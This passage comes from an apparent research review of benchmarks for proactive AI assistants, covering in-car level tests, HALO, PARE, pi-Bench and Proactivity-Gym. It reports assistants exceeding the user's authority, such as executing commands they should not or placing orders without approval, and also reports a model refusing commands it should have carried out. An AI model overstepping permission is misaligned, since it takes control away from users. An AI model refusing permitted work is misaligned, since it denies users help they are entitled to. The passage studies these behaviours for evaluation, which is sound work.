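The 118 undershoots consist of the 94 cases where the model asked a question when it should have acted, 18 dialogues at Level 2 that raters placed at Level 1, and six others. Nearly a third of the dialogues ran at Level 5, where an assistant can't overshoot, so the undershoots don't show that the model was generally too passive. If all five levels counted equally, overshoots would make up 7.5% of completed dialogues and undershoots 8.6%.

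*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single match rate can hide how often a model acts when it shouldn't. The researchers gave five models 202 in-car voice commands, along with who was speaking and what the car was doing, and had them choose among seven responses, including executing the command, refusing it and asking for confirmation. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right response 61.4% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B 40.1%. But the 8B model wrongly executed 22 of the 161 commands that called for a different response, while the 3B model wrongly executed six.

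The smaller model also refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out, so part of its safety came from refusing too much. A count of unapproved acts can therefore mislead on its own too, and it is best to publish both unapproved acts and wrong refusals next to the overall rate.

### Whether the queries differed by level

The dialogues at the five levels add up to exactly 1,275, so each query appears to have run at only one level. The rates may therefore reflect differences between the queries as well as between the instructions. Du and colleagues do not explain how they assigned queries to levels, and the split is very uneven, with 177 dialogues at Level 4 and 408 at Level 5.

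The appendices list the opening lines for a separate study with 40 participants, and these differ by level. At Level 1 the user gives a command, such as "Hi, open the sunroof." At Levels 2 and 3 the user makes a remark, such as "I feel very hungry." At Levels 4 and 5 the assistant speaks first, for example "It's dinner time. Do you need me to recommend nearby restaurants for you?"

If the main test used the same design, the opening line revealed much of the answer. The ratings are consistent with this. None of the 652 completed dialogues at Levels 1 to 3 received a 4 or 5, and only four of the 543 at Levels 4 and 5 received less than a 4. The model may have followed its instructions very well, or the raters may just have noticed who spoke first. In the second case, the model's only real choice at Levels 4 and 5 was between asking and acting, and it could have scored 50% by choosing at random.

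The test lacks a control run without any level instruction. An ordinary assistant that hears "open the sunroof" will usually open it, which is Level 1 behaviour, so a high rate at Level 1 might have little to do with the level instruction. Pochampally demonstrates this kind of problem with a crude rule that picks a response by looking for certain words. The rule agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models achieved. But when one important detail of a scenario changed, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule changed its response in only nine of 48 cases. The language models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of those cases.

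A better design would run the same queries, with the same driver profile, at all five levels, so that any difference between levels would come from the instruction. With 255 queries this would produce 1,275 dialogues, so the raters would have no more work than before.

### What the rate leaves out

The attainment rate measures how often the assistant acts at the requested level of proactivity. The setting is useful to the driver only if the assistant follows it. Other aspects of proactivity need different tests.

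In the in-car test, the model was given the same level descriptions that the raters applied, so the rate doesn't show how proactive an assistant is without instructions. In the benchmark by Harfi and colleagues, the assistant has to detect an implied need without being told to look for one, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

The rate also doesn't show whether the requested level suited the situation. An assistant instructed to act at Level 5 can close the windows on a driver who was enjoying the breeze and still count as having attained its level. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained clinical models to choose between reactive and proactive behaviour based on the context, and to begin each answer with a marker for that choice. If a clinician asked a model to confirm a medication list that included a drug the patient was allergic to, the right choice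 was to be proactive and warn the clinician. In a blind comparison, clinicians found that these models balanced useful suggestions and restraint better than agents that had only received instructions. This is some evidence that following a level and choosing one are separate skills.

The attainment rate also doesn't measure timing or false alarms. Every query gave the assistant something to do, so silence was never the right response, and an assistant that constantly interrupted the driver could still score 100%. Other measures address this gap, such as PROBE, which counts false interruptions and missed opportunities, according to Bui and Evangelopoulos.

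The raters also judged only what the assistant wrote. The assistant had two functions, which retrieved facts and level descriptions, and neither could operate the car. "Acting" at Levels 3 and 5 therefore meant announcing an action. *Policy as Code* (2026) describes a stricter test called CAR-bench, which gives an in-car assistant 58 connected tools and 19 policies to follow. The evaluator runs the tools so that it can score each call.

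An assistant that writes "Shall I?" in a test dialogue may not ask when it has real controls. Pochampally presented the same 48 scenarios to ten models in two ways, first as a proposed action to judge and then as a task to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two versions differed in several ways, such as whether the model saw the proposed action.

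Finally, the rate comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure whether performance is stable over repeated trials or days of use. CAR-bench credits a task only if the assistant passes it in three separate trials. If the in-car assistant had an independent 83.0% chance of being on target each time, it would be on target in all three trials for only 57% of queries. If it always missed on the same queries, the figure would stay at 83%, and a driver could learn to expect those mistakes, which wouldn't be possible if they were random.

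Small changes in wording can also matter. Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 to 52.5 points, depending on the model. Du and colleagues tested only one description of each level, so their rates reflect those descriptions as well as the model.

### Later use

Nobody appears to have replicated the attainment rate or applied it to another model. Du and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo with three older dialogue systems, but only on whether they completed the tasks. Susak and colleagues cite the five levels in their 2026 study of in-car assistants, but they graded autonomy on a different scale and had 19 participants rate the assistant's usefulness, predictability and mental demand. These ratings show whether people liked the behaviour, but they don't measure whether the assistant kept to its assigned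 level.

Newer models would probably score much higher. Pochampally gave three models from 2026 written rules that determined whether to act or ask, and each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of case was between 97.3% and 100%. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. But such rules are easier to follow than a general description of a level, which leaves the model to decide what the driver probably wants. If a replication found rates close to 100%, the few remaining misses would be useful mainly for showing whether the models were too proactive or not proactive enough.

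## Measures of whether unprompted help was right

An assistant can have a high proactivity attainment rate and still interrupt people for no good reason. To find out whether the help was right, an evaluator has to check, for each moment, whether the user needed something and whether the assistant stepped in.

### Hits, false alarms and missed needs

If the user has a need, the assistant can score a hit by intervening or miss the need by staying silent. If the user has no need, it can raise a false alarm or show restraint. The standard measures are ratios of these four counts:

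- **Precision** = hits / (hits + false alarms). This is the share of interventions that were right.
- **Recall** = hits / (hits + missed needs). This is the share of needs that the assistant met.
- **False-alarm rate** = false alarms / (false alarms + restraint). This is the share of moments without a need at which the assistant intervened anyway.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is a kind of average that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

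Suppose an evaluator tests three assistants on the same 100 moments, and the user has a real need at 20 of them. Assistant A always intervenes. Assistant B intervenes 15 times and is right 12 times. Assistant C never intervenes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| False alarms | 80 | 3 | 0 |
| Missed needs | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Restraint | 0 | 77 | 80 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.80 | Undefined |
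| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Net benefit | −100 | +30 | 0 |

The last row uses assumed values of 5 points for each need met and minus 2 for each interruption, even a welcome one, because the user has to stop and read it. A gains 100 points for the needs it meets but loses 200 for its interruptions. B gains 60 and loses 30.

F1 ranks A above C, although A leaves the user worse off than having no assistant. The F1 formula leaves out correct silences, so C gets no credit for its 80. Plain accuracy, the share of all moments handled correctly, has the opposite fault. C scores 80%, only nine points below B, without helping anybody.

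The ranking also depends on the penalty for an interruption, which F1 leaves out. If each interruption carried a penalty of 0.4 instead of 2, A would score +60 and B +54, so constant interruption would be the better policy. F1 in effect weights a false alarm and a missed need equally, whereas Horvitz's rule requires an explicit value for each.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied these counts to assistants built on language models. In its test, ProactiveBench (separate from the similarly named *ProactBench* by Harfi and colleagues), the assistant receives a description of what a user is doing while coding, writing or going about daily life, and either proposes a task or proposes nothing. A response counts as correct if the user would accept the proposal, or if the assistant proposes nothing and the user needs nothing.

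The best model, a small one that Lu and colleagues trained for the task, reached an F1 of 66.47% on 233 test events. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people needed help. An assistant that always intervened, and offered the right help whenever it was needed, would score 33% if people needed help a fifth of the time and 67% if they needed it half the time.

ProactiveBench gives the assistant a feed of recent events that already contains the evidence of a need. In PROBE, a 2025 benchmark by Pasternak and colleagues, needs are harder to find. Oh and colleagues describe PROBE as a test of whether agents can find problems in a user's records and choose actions to fix them. In such a test, an assistant can miss a need because it never opened the right file or because it misjudged what it saw.

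### Acceptance and proposal rates

Labelling every moment as a need or no need is slow, and the user's reply to a proposal can serve as a substitute. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built a simulated phone, called PARE for short, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The user model has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant watches, looks things up, and either waits or proposes a task, which it may carry out only if the user agrees. Two of the measures are:

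*Acceptance rate* = accepted proposals / all proposals

*Proposal rate* = turns with a proposal / all turns

The acceptance rate is precision as judged by the user. The proposal rate measures how often the assistant interrupts the user, which matters because one assistant may interrupt far more often than another with a similar acceptance rate. The table shows how four of the seven models scored on 143 tasks. The models date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well current assistants perform, but the relationships between the measures are still useful.

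| Model | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |

GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and its acceptance rate was eight points lower. This works out to about 8.4 unaccepted proposals per 100 turns for GPT-5, compared with 2.8 for Claude.

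Neither rate measures missed needs or the quality of the work that follows, so Nathani and colleagues also report the share of tasks completed. For example, the user model accepted most of Qwen 3 4B's proposals, but Qwen often failed to carry them out.

The assistants were also erratic, which averages don't show. When Nathani and colleagues ran every task four times, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at least once on 60.8% of the tasks but all four times on only 18.2%. The second figure would matter more to a user deciding whether to rely on an assistant.

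### Timing and false triggers

An assistant can identify a real need and still act too soon or too late. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an assistant that follows a conversation between a professional and a client, such as a loan officer and a borrower, and prepares software actions for them. A language model first read each conversation to the end and marked the window of turns in which each action would have been ready to run. Because the measure uses a window, an assistant can act a little earlier than the annotating model would have and still be right.

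At each turn, the assistant predicts a set of actions and marks some of them as ready to run. Ding and colleagues calculate three timing measures from these predictions:

*Proactive timing* = predicted actions that come no later than the end of their window / all predicted actions

*Fault trigger rate* = ready actions outside the reference / all ready actions

*Ready action rate* = ready actions / all predicted actions

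A low ready action rate means the assistant is hesitant. If the ready action rate and the fault trigger rate are both high, it is too eager. On customer-support conversations, an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned before answering had a timing score of 18.4% and a fault trigger rate of 3.1%. One training method raised the timing score to 25.2% but also raised the fault trigger rate to 10.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false trigger does.

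The timing formula does not penalize acting too early. An action proposed in the first minute counts as on time if it eventually becomes appropriate. The fault trigger rate might correct for this, but its formula compares an action with a set of turns, so it is unclear whether the right action taken too early counts as a fault.

Nathani and colleagues judge whether a proposal came too early by what the user does next. Suppose the assistant proposes a meeting based on a new email when the user has seen only the notification. The user may leave the proposal unanswered and open the email first. This happened with 17.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 74.7% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because most of these proposals were still unanswered when the simulations stopped after ten turns, and the user might have accepted some of them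 later.

### Hidden intents

People who ask for something usually leave out part of what they want. *π-Bench* (2026) measures how much of that unstated part an assistant deals with before the user has to explain it. Its 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, contain 524 of these hidden intents. One might be a file-naming convention that the user and the assistant agreed on in an earlier session.

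By the end of a task, every hidden intent has one of three labels. It is "completed" if the assistant acted on it without being told, "inferred" if the assistant asked a question that drew it out, and "provided" if the user had to volunteer it. The score is:

*Proactivity* = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

A separate completeness score gives the percentage of checklist items that the work satisfies. The simulated user eventually supplies anything the assistant has missed, so a passive assistant can still produce good work. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but 43.1% for proactivity, while Seed2.0 Pro scored 52.1% for completeness and 58.4% for proactivity. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score of the nine models, at 67.0%.

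The proactivity formula gives equal credit for doing and asking, on the grounds that the assistant takes the initiative either way and that some matters are better settled with a question. This reasonably measures who found the requirement. But an assistant that settles seven of ten intents without asking gets the same 70% score as one that asks seven questions, even though the first takes more risks and the second gives the user more to answer. The formula also doesn't penalize needless questions or unwanted additions, so it resembles recall without precision.

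In practice, the scores mostly reflect hidden intents that the assistants completed (44% to 63%, depending on the model) rather than ones they drew out by asking (8% to 12%). Memory also contributed. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across the three models tested, while completeness fell by only 2.5.

Most of the intents in *π-Bench* are details of a task the user has already requested. A high score is therefore good evidence that an assistant can fill in missing details of a task, but much weaker evidence that it would notice a problem the user hasn't mentioned, such as a cancelled train.

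### Why people reject unprompted help

A low acceptance rate doesn't show what was wrong with the help. In *HALO* (October 2026), Pei, Wang and colleagues published a test in which people gave reasons for their rejections. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models.

The test has 400 scenarios spread over 50 fictional people's email, calendar, chat, contacts, payments, databases and files. Each scenario contains one of four types of need:

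- **Dependency.** Something the person will need for a future activity is missing.
- **Blockage.** An activity has started and cannot continue.
- **Risk.** Something bad may happen but has not happened yet.
- **Opportunity.** The person could gain something, but loses nothing by ignoring it.

A scenario unfolds over four to six events, such as an incoming message or a change to the calendar. The testers stop it after one of these events, and the assistant can search the person's records for as long as it likes before it takes one action or none. Annotators placed the response at one of four action levels:

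- **L0, observation.** The assistant looks but does not intervene.
- **L1, attention.** It draws the person's attention to something.
- **L2, preparation.** It prepares material, such as a draft, without committing the person to anything.
- **L3, execution.** It does something with outside effects, such as sending a message or making a payment.

A more proactive response isn't always better. For example, if an assistant sees a trip on the user's calendar and finds that supplies are missing, it may be right to remind the user but wrong to buy the supplies. Annotators accepted a response if it was useful, well founded, well timed and within the assistant's authority. They also accepted silence when it was right. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it was too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

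| Model | Accepted | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Premature | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.88% | 30.13% | 7.38% | 10.50% | 7.00% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.75% | 31.75% | 6.75% | 10.88% | 8.38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.25% | 3.63% | 0.88% | 21.38% | 14.63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.63% | 2.63% | 0.13% | 24.25% | 16.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.75% | 3.88% | 0.13% | 27.63% | 19.25% |
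| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.13% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 25.38% | 19.75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 54.13% | 4.88% | 0.75% | 23.88% | 18.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.75% | 2.50% | 0.13% | 26.25% | 14.75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.50% | 20.63% | 9.63% | 22.50% | 11.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.38% | 5.00% | 1.50% | 27.75% | 17.25% |

Each model's percentages are shares of its 800 responses, and a response can be both premature and excessive. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses in total and judged 2,188 of them (61.20%) premature, excessive or both. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help, and excessive help was about twice as common as insufficient help.

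Pei and colleagues record an inaction error only when an assistant stays silent and should have helped. Qwen3.8-27B had a 0% inaction error rate, similar to assistant A's perfect recall, but it stayed silent in only three of 800 responses and so had almost no opportunity to make that error. It intervened in the other 797, and annotators rejected 359 of those interventions. Overall, they accepted 55.13% of its responses.

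Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 182 of the 241 cases where it stayed silent, although its 59 wrong silences make it look worse in the inaction column. Annotators accepted 72% of its interventions, compared with 55% for Qwen3.8-27B.

The annotators judged the responses but did not separately label which of the 800 moments called for help, so neither recall nor the true rate of missed needs can be calculated from the published results.

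Intervening more often can either lower or raise acceptance. Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 moments that both faced. Pro intervened 29 points more often, gaining 6 points of acceptance from extra useful interventions but losing 21 by speaking when silence was right. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models at 201 shared moments, the larger model intervened 27 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B. Its acceptance was 14 points higher, mainly because the smaller model often did nothing or too little.

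Annotators rejected 991 interventions even though they came at the right moment. Just over half of the reminders in this group gave too little help, while three-quarters of the executed actions did too much. In one family scenario, a stored authorisation allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

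Annotators accepted reminders more often when the assistant had retrieved a record or the text of a file (59.0%) than when it had not (40.8%). Part of this gap arises because some models search more than others and some situations involve more searching. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and adjusted for the model, the gap narrowed to about 9 percentage points.

The 61.20% figure is not an estimate for daily life, because the designers required every scenario to include a point at which help would come too soon and deliberately tested the assistants on an even spread of points. The figure ranged from 44% to 80% of rejections across the ten models and exceeded half for six of them. Only one annotator judged each response, and Pei and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators. Small gaps in the table, such as the 2.5 points between DeepSeek V4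 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash, could therefore be noise.

### Priorities and permission

Each moment in that test is independent, so an assistant's choices never affect later moments. Proactivity-Gym, built by Oh and colleagues, tests assistants over seven to ten simulated days. It has ten scenarios, each with three versions of the user who differ in how much they delegate. In the scenario about buying a monitor, one user wants to approve the £160 order, while another has authorised the assistant to place it.

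Three of the scores cover different ways of going wrong:

- **Task capability** runs from 0 to 100 and combines fixed checks with the verdicts of model judges. It covers whether the assistant found the need, used the right evidence and did the work well.
- **Temporal allocation** is the share of runs in which the assistant dealt with the urgent one of two competing tasks and explicitly put off the other.
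- **Depth agreement** is the share of tasks on which the assistant went exactly as far as the user wanted, for example by suggesting an order and not placing it.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and various harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for task capability, 51.7% for temporal allocation and 52.4% for depth agreement. Every other model averaged below 20% for temporal allocation and between 39% and 51% for depth agreement. The models ran with reasoning switched off. Setting GPT-5.6 Sol to its highest reasoning effort raised its task capability from 50.0 to 58.9, but its depth agreement only from 51.2% to 53.9%.

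Claude Opus 5 scored 41.1% for temporal allocation in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw, a large difference between harnesses that its average does not show. The score therefore measures the whole system, not just the model.

An assistant can choose the right task and still score low on temporal allocation, because it must also explicitly postpone the other task. On the second day of the monitor scenario, the user has a single 20-minute phone session. Reviewing the purchase takes ten minutes and orders close at noon, while discussing the warranty takes 20 minutes and can wait for weeks. An assistant that reviews the purchase but never mentions the warranty scores zero. Across all the combinations, the assistants chose the urgent task in 44.3% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 10.8%. The strict rule is defensible, since a user who hears nothing about the warranty may assume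 that the assistant has forgotten it.

The depth errors often came from doing too little. When the user had fully delegated a task, the assistants made no valid attempt at it in 77.2% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46.0%. Pei and colleagues found that assistants mostly do too much, but the two tests measure different things. In their earlier test, many of the rejections were for speaking too soon, and 69% of all responses were reminders. Proactivity-Gym mainly tests whether the assistant will finish a job it clearly has permission to do. Current models may well speak too soon and still be too slow to act, and a single score for "too proactive" or "not proactive enough" would hide that.

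### What model judges miss

Having people grade thousands of responses is expensive, so most benchmarks use model judges for at least part of the scoring. The judges' reliability depends on what they are grading.

Model judges work best when they check something specific. *π-Bench* uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether the assistant dealt with each hidden intent. Three human experts reviewed 120 task records and disagreed with 1.48% of those decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with 0.90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2.05%. The reviewers were checking decisions GPT-5.4 had already made, which may have raised agreement somewhat. The low disagreement is still reassuring, particularly because GPT-5.4 also had the highest proactivity score and might have favoured itself.

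Deciding whether anyone wanted the help is much harder. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with the majority verdict of three people on 120 cases. The two matched in every case where an assistant had offered welcome help or rightly stayed silent, but in only 3.33% of cases where it had missed a need for help and in none where it had offered unwanted help. These rates imply that GPT-4o approved the assistant's behavior in 119 of the 120 cases. Its F1 score was 67.04%, compared with 66.67% for a judge that approved everything.

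GPT-4o is an old model, and even when it was current, the problem was partly fixable. After training on 1,640 human-labelled cases, a small Llama model identified every false alarm in the test and reached an F1 of 91.80%.

The same remedy worked less well in 2026, when Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 7,600 of their human verdicts. Its agreement with people on 400 other verdicts rose from 48.5% to 56.0%. Their annotators accepted 55.3% of all responses, so a judge that always answered "acceptable" would probably have done about as well. Training also reduced the model's accuracy on whether an intervention did too little or too much, from 57.1% to 41.9%. A larger judge might do better, but Pei and colleagues tried only two small ones. Their verdicts may also be harder to learn because each one came from a single person and covered usefulness, timing, evidence and authority together.

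In Proactivity-Gym, two model judges read each user's full history with the assistant and rated how far that user would trust it. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5, with 4.72 for how understandable it was and 4.60 for competence. Yet it went as far as the user wanted (depth agreement) on only about half the tasks. Across all runs, trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement.

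Oh and colleagues infer that the judges gave most weight to the quality of the work and tolerated assistants that went further, or less far, than the user wanted. That fits the correlations, but they did not test it, and their judging prompt could also explain the result. They told the judges to rate five qualities: understandability, competence, reliability, personal attachment, and faith in how the system would handle new situations. None of these measures whether the assistant stayed within what the user permitted. An assistant that places an order without approval and then reports it clearly may really be understandable and competent.

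The type of mismatch may also matter. In many mismatches, the assistant only suggested something the user had told it to do, and an unnecessary question like this looks polite in a log.

People in the accompanying 30-person study did lose trust after a single mismatch, even when the work was correct. But they rated short logs written to make the mismatch obvious, while the model judges rated long, messy runs. Giving the model judges the same short logs would show how much of the difference comes from the judges rather than the logs.

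Using two judges helps with some of these problems. In Proactivity-Gym, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average completeness score of 0.345 and Qwen3.8-27B gave 0.179, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. But the two judges ranked the systems almost identically on task capability, which makes rankings safer to quote than scores.

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading. The two judges gave the same verdict on temporal allocation in 89.7% of runs, but because both failed most runs, they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding a second judge also doesn't reveal errors that both judges make. The two judges' trust ratings had a correlation of 0.89, but neither judge's ratings had much to do with whether the assistant respected the user's limits.

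### Simulated users and human raters

Model judges mostly read a record of an interaction afterwards, whereas a simulated user takes part in it. This lets researchers study what happens after the assistant intervenes. The simulated user can refuse a proposal, supply a missing detail or withdraw permission, and the assistant has to respond. Researchers can also repeat the same situation many times, as Nathani and colleagues did to find out how erratically their assistants behaved.

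The weakness is that the designers choose how patient the simulated user is. Nathani and colleagues tested this by changing the model that played the user in 50 of their scenarios. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate as the assistant was 79.8% when GPT-5-mini played the user and 49.5% when another copy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. Neither rate can therefore be used to predict how often real people would accept the assistant's proposals.

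In Nathani and colleagues' tests, the ranking of the assistants by task success changed with the user model. With GPT-5-mini as the user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 45.5% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 35.0%. With Qwen 3 4B as the user, Gemini 3 Flash completed 44.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 36.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked first on acceptance with every user model, but the task success results contradict the paper's conclusion that the ranking held regardless of the user model.

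Oh and colleagues reduce this variation by using fixed rules to decide whether the simulated user approves, declines or postpones a request. The language model only puts the answer into words. This makes the simulated user consistent from run to run, and so well suited to testing whether an assistant respects stated limits. It cannot show whether people would have set those limits, or how annoyed they would be by repeated requests over a day.

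Human raters are the best available check on whether an intervention seems reasonable, and their ratings are the only standard for testing model judges. In Lu and colleagues' study, three annotators were over 91% consistent on whether a proposal was acceptable, so people can agree on fairly simple cases. It is less clear whether they agree on harder ones, such as whether a message with two extra details went too far. Pei and colleagues note that some users would welcome a borderline response that others would find intrusive, and that their annotators had similar backgrounds.

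The raters in these tests were also judging on behalf of somebody else. They read about a fictional person's calendar with full attention and had no work of their own to return to, so the interruption didn't disrupt them. Their ratings therefore can't establish the penalty per interruption, which the 100-moment example set at 2. Measuring it requires studying the people being interrupted, for example in randomised trials like those of the mobile health apps that An takes as a model.

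## Which level of proactivity people prefer

An assistant can be as proactive as its designer intended and still annoy its users. User studies give little evidence that people always prefer more proactivity. People tend to like an assistant that infers a lot about what they want, but many want a say before it acts, and how much depends on the task and the moment. Most of this evidence comes from short experiments with young adults, so it mainly reflects their first impressions.

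### Five levels in a parked car

Du and colleagues had 40 people try all five levels of their in-car scale in random order. The participants sat in a stationary car, facing a curved screen that showed a moving scene, and talked to the assistant. After each level they rated the assistant from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 3.68 | 4.95 | 5.83 | 6.32 | **6.47** |
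| Helpfulness | 3.76 | 4.93 | 5.45 | **5.98** | 5.47 |
| Naturalness | 4.17 | 5.07 | 5.74 | **6.19** | 4.28 |
| Acceptance | 4.67 | 5.35 | 5.80 | **6.42** | 6.20 |
| Appropriateness | 4.55 | 4.75 | 5.00 | **5.92** | 4.88 |
| Usability | 3.74 | 4.67 | 5.14 | **5.62** | 4.94 |

Participants rated Level 4, at which the assistant draws on the driver's history but asks before acting, highest on every measure except perceived autonomy. At Level 5, the assistant infers just as much but acts without asking. Participants found this barely more natural than an assistant that only obeys commands, but they gave it the second-highest rating for acceptance, so they seem to have found it more odd than objectionable.

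Du and colleagues conclude that an assistant suits drivers best when it makes strong assumptions and asks for confirmation, but their ratings don't show that people always prefer to be asked. Levels 2 and 3 also differ in whether the assistant asks or acts, but at both levels the driver has first made a remark such as "I'm feeling hot". Drivers rated the assistant better when it acted. The table shows how much the ratings changed when the assistant acted instead of asking.

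| | After a remark (Level 3 minus Level 2) | Assistant speaks first (Level 5 minus Level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.52 | −0.51 |
| Naturalness | +0.67 | −1.91 |
| Acceptance | +0.45 | −0.22 |
| Appropriateness | +0.25 | −1.04 |
| Usability | +0.47 | −0.68 |

This is likely because a driver who has just complained about the heat has more or less asked for something, so "Shall I?" only adds a step. When nobody has spoken, the assistant surprises the driver by acting. The Level 3 assistant also checked details, such as whether 25 degrees would do, so the driver kept part of the decision.

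Perceived autonomy rose at every step, even from Level 3 to Level 4, where the assistant goes from acting to asking. Participants seem to have thought of an autonomous assistant as one that speaks first, which is closer to initiative than to acting without confirmation. This gives some support to ranking Level 4 above Level 3. However, the ratings for the top levels were close, and Level 5 did not differ significantly from Level 3 or Level 4. Du and colleagues still treat the ratings as confirming their hypothesis that the assistant would seem significantly more autonomous as the level rose.

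The participants were aged 18 to 35 and came from a university and some technology companies. Sessions lasted about an hour. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the short tests and small number of questions may have biased the results. Participants had to select each level in the simulator before talking to it, so they probably knew which one they were rating. Each level had its own ten opening lines, so some of the differences between levels may come from the requests. Unwanted actions did no harm in a parked car, which may have made Level 5 look better than it would on the road.

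It is also unclear how much control participants thought they had at Level 5. By definition, the driver can stop the action at this level, but the results describe the level as "operating without user control". If participants had the same impression, they were comparing having to confirm an action with having no control over it, and we can learn little from their ratings about how they would feel about a veto.

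### Which functions people would hand over

People may prefer different levels of proactivity for different functions. For example, a driver may want to approve changes to the cabin temperature but not care about approving a weather report. Zepf and colleagues asked 126 licensed drivers which levels would suit 14 car functions. Their scale runs from no support (Level 0) through suggestions, approval and veto to the system acting without any of these steps (Level 4). Participants answered an online survey that named each function without describing a situation, and they did not try an assistant.

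| Function | Average level chosen |
|---|---|
| Provide a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Provide traffic news | 1.77 |
| Select a parking space | 1.71 |
| Adjust the temperature | 1.66 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

Eleven of the 14 averages were between Level 1 and Level 2, which partly reflects a split between people who wanted no help (Level 0) and people who were happy for the car to act if they approved it first (Level 2). Participants could choose more than one level for a function, and they chose Level 0 most often (575 times), followed by Level 2 (534) and Level 1 (465). They chose a veto 258 times, less than half as often as approval.

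Participants chose lower levels for functions that they thought could endanger safety, invade their privacy or embarrass them. They chose higher levels for functions that they thought would make driving safer, or that would feel "magical" by exceeding their expectations. Risk can't fully explain their choices, because they would let the car do more when overtaking than when changing the song. A wrong song is harmless, but choosing music is a matter of taste and many people enjoy doing it. The figure for films may be low mainly because people don't normally watch films while driving.

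### How much people differ

Zepf and colleagues attribute 20% of the variance in preferred levels to differences between functions and 20% to differences between people. The remaining 60% comes from noise and from individual people preferring different levels for particular functions.

For example, the average level across all 14 functions is about 1.6, and the weather update is 1.2 levels above that. A cautious driver who usually chooses half a level less than other people should therefore choose about 2.3 for the weather update. If this driver chooses Level 0 because they can't stand a car that talks about the weather, neither the function nor their general caution explains the gap of 2.3, so it counts toward the remaining 60%.

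Even very good defaults would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place. Setting the best possible level for each function would remove 20% of the variance, which reduces the typical gap between the setting and what a person wants (the standard deviation) by only about 11%. Also adjusting for each person's general level of caution would bring the reduction to about 23%.

It isn't clear how much of the 60% a more personal setting could capture. Each person answered once per function, so a firm preference and a careless click look the same in the data. People may also have imagined different situations, such as the car texting "running late" to a partner or writing to their boss. If so, the setting would have to depend on the message as well as the person.

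The same problem limited Zepf and colleagues' software for recommending levels from a function's characteristics. It ranked unseen functions fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 between predicted and actual averages. It was much worse at predicting individuals' choices for those functions. The main models reached an F1 of 39% to 40%, compared with 37.5% for a rule that named all five levels every time.

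### When a question is a distraction

Asking requires a driver in traffic to listen and answer, a drawback that can't be observed in a parked car. Susak and colleagues came closer to traffic conditions with a virtual-reality simulator. Their 19 participants drove the same urban route 28 times, while an assistant intervened to redirect them to a parking space. On 15 of those drives, software varied the assistant's autonomy across the same five levels as in the survey of 14 functions, and used the driver's ratings to choose what to try next.

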